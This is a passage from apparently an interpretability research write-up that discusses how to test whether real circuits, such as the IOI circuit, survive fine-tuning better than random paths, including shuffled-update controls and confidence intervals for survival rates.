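The shuffled updates help explain why real circuits survive better than random paths, if they do. If real circuits have this advantage under both real and shuffled updates, their edges may just be stronger or depend less on cancellation. If they have it only when the fine-tuning data require the behaviour, training is probably maintaining them, and stability under unrelated fine-tuning would be much weaker evidence that a circuit is real.

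If random paths rarely survive, the test needs many of them to estimate their survival rate precisely. Suppose 70% of real circuits survive and 1 of 20 random paths survives. The 95% confidence interval for the random survival rate runs from about 0.1% to 25%, so the likelihood ratio could be from about 3 to 550. If 50 of 1,000 random paths survive instead, the ratio is between about 11 and 19, as long as the 70% is accurate.

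The survival rate of real circuits is harder to estimate, because researchers have described few circuits in detail. If four of six survived, the confidence interval would run from about 22% to 96%. Compiled transformers could provide more known circuits, but a compiler sets their weights, so these circuits haven't survived thousands of noisy training updates.

Even a single circuit can be compared with random paths. If the IOI circuit kept 80% of its effect and only 10 of 1,000 matched random paths kept as large a share of theirs, it would be unusually stable for a path of its size and strength. Finding out whether real circuits are typically this stable would require testing many more of them.
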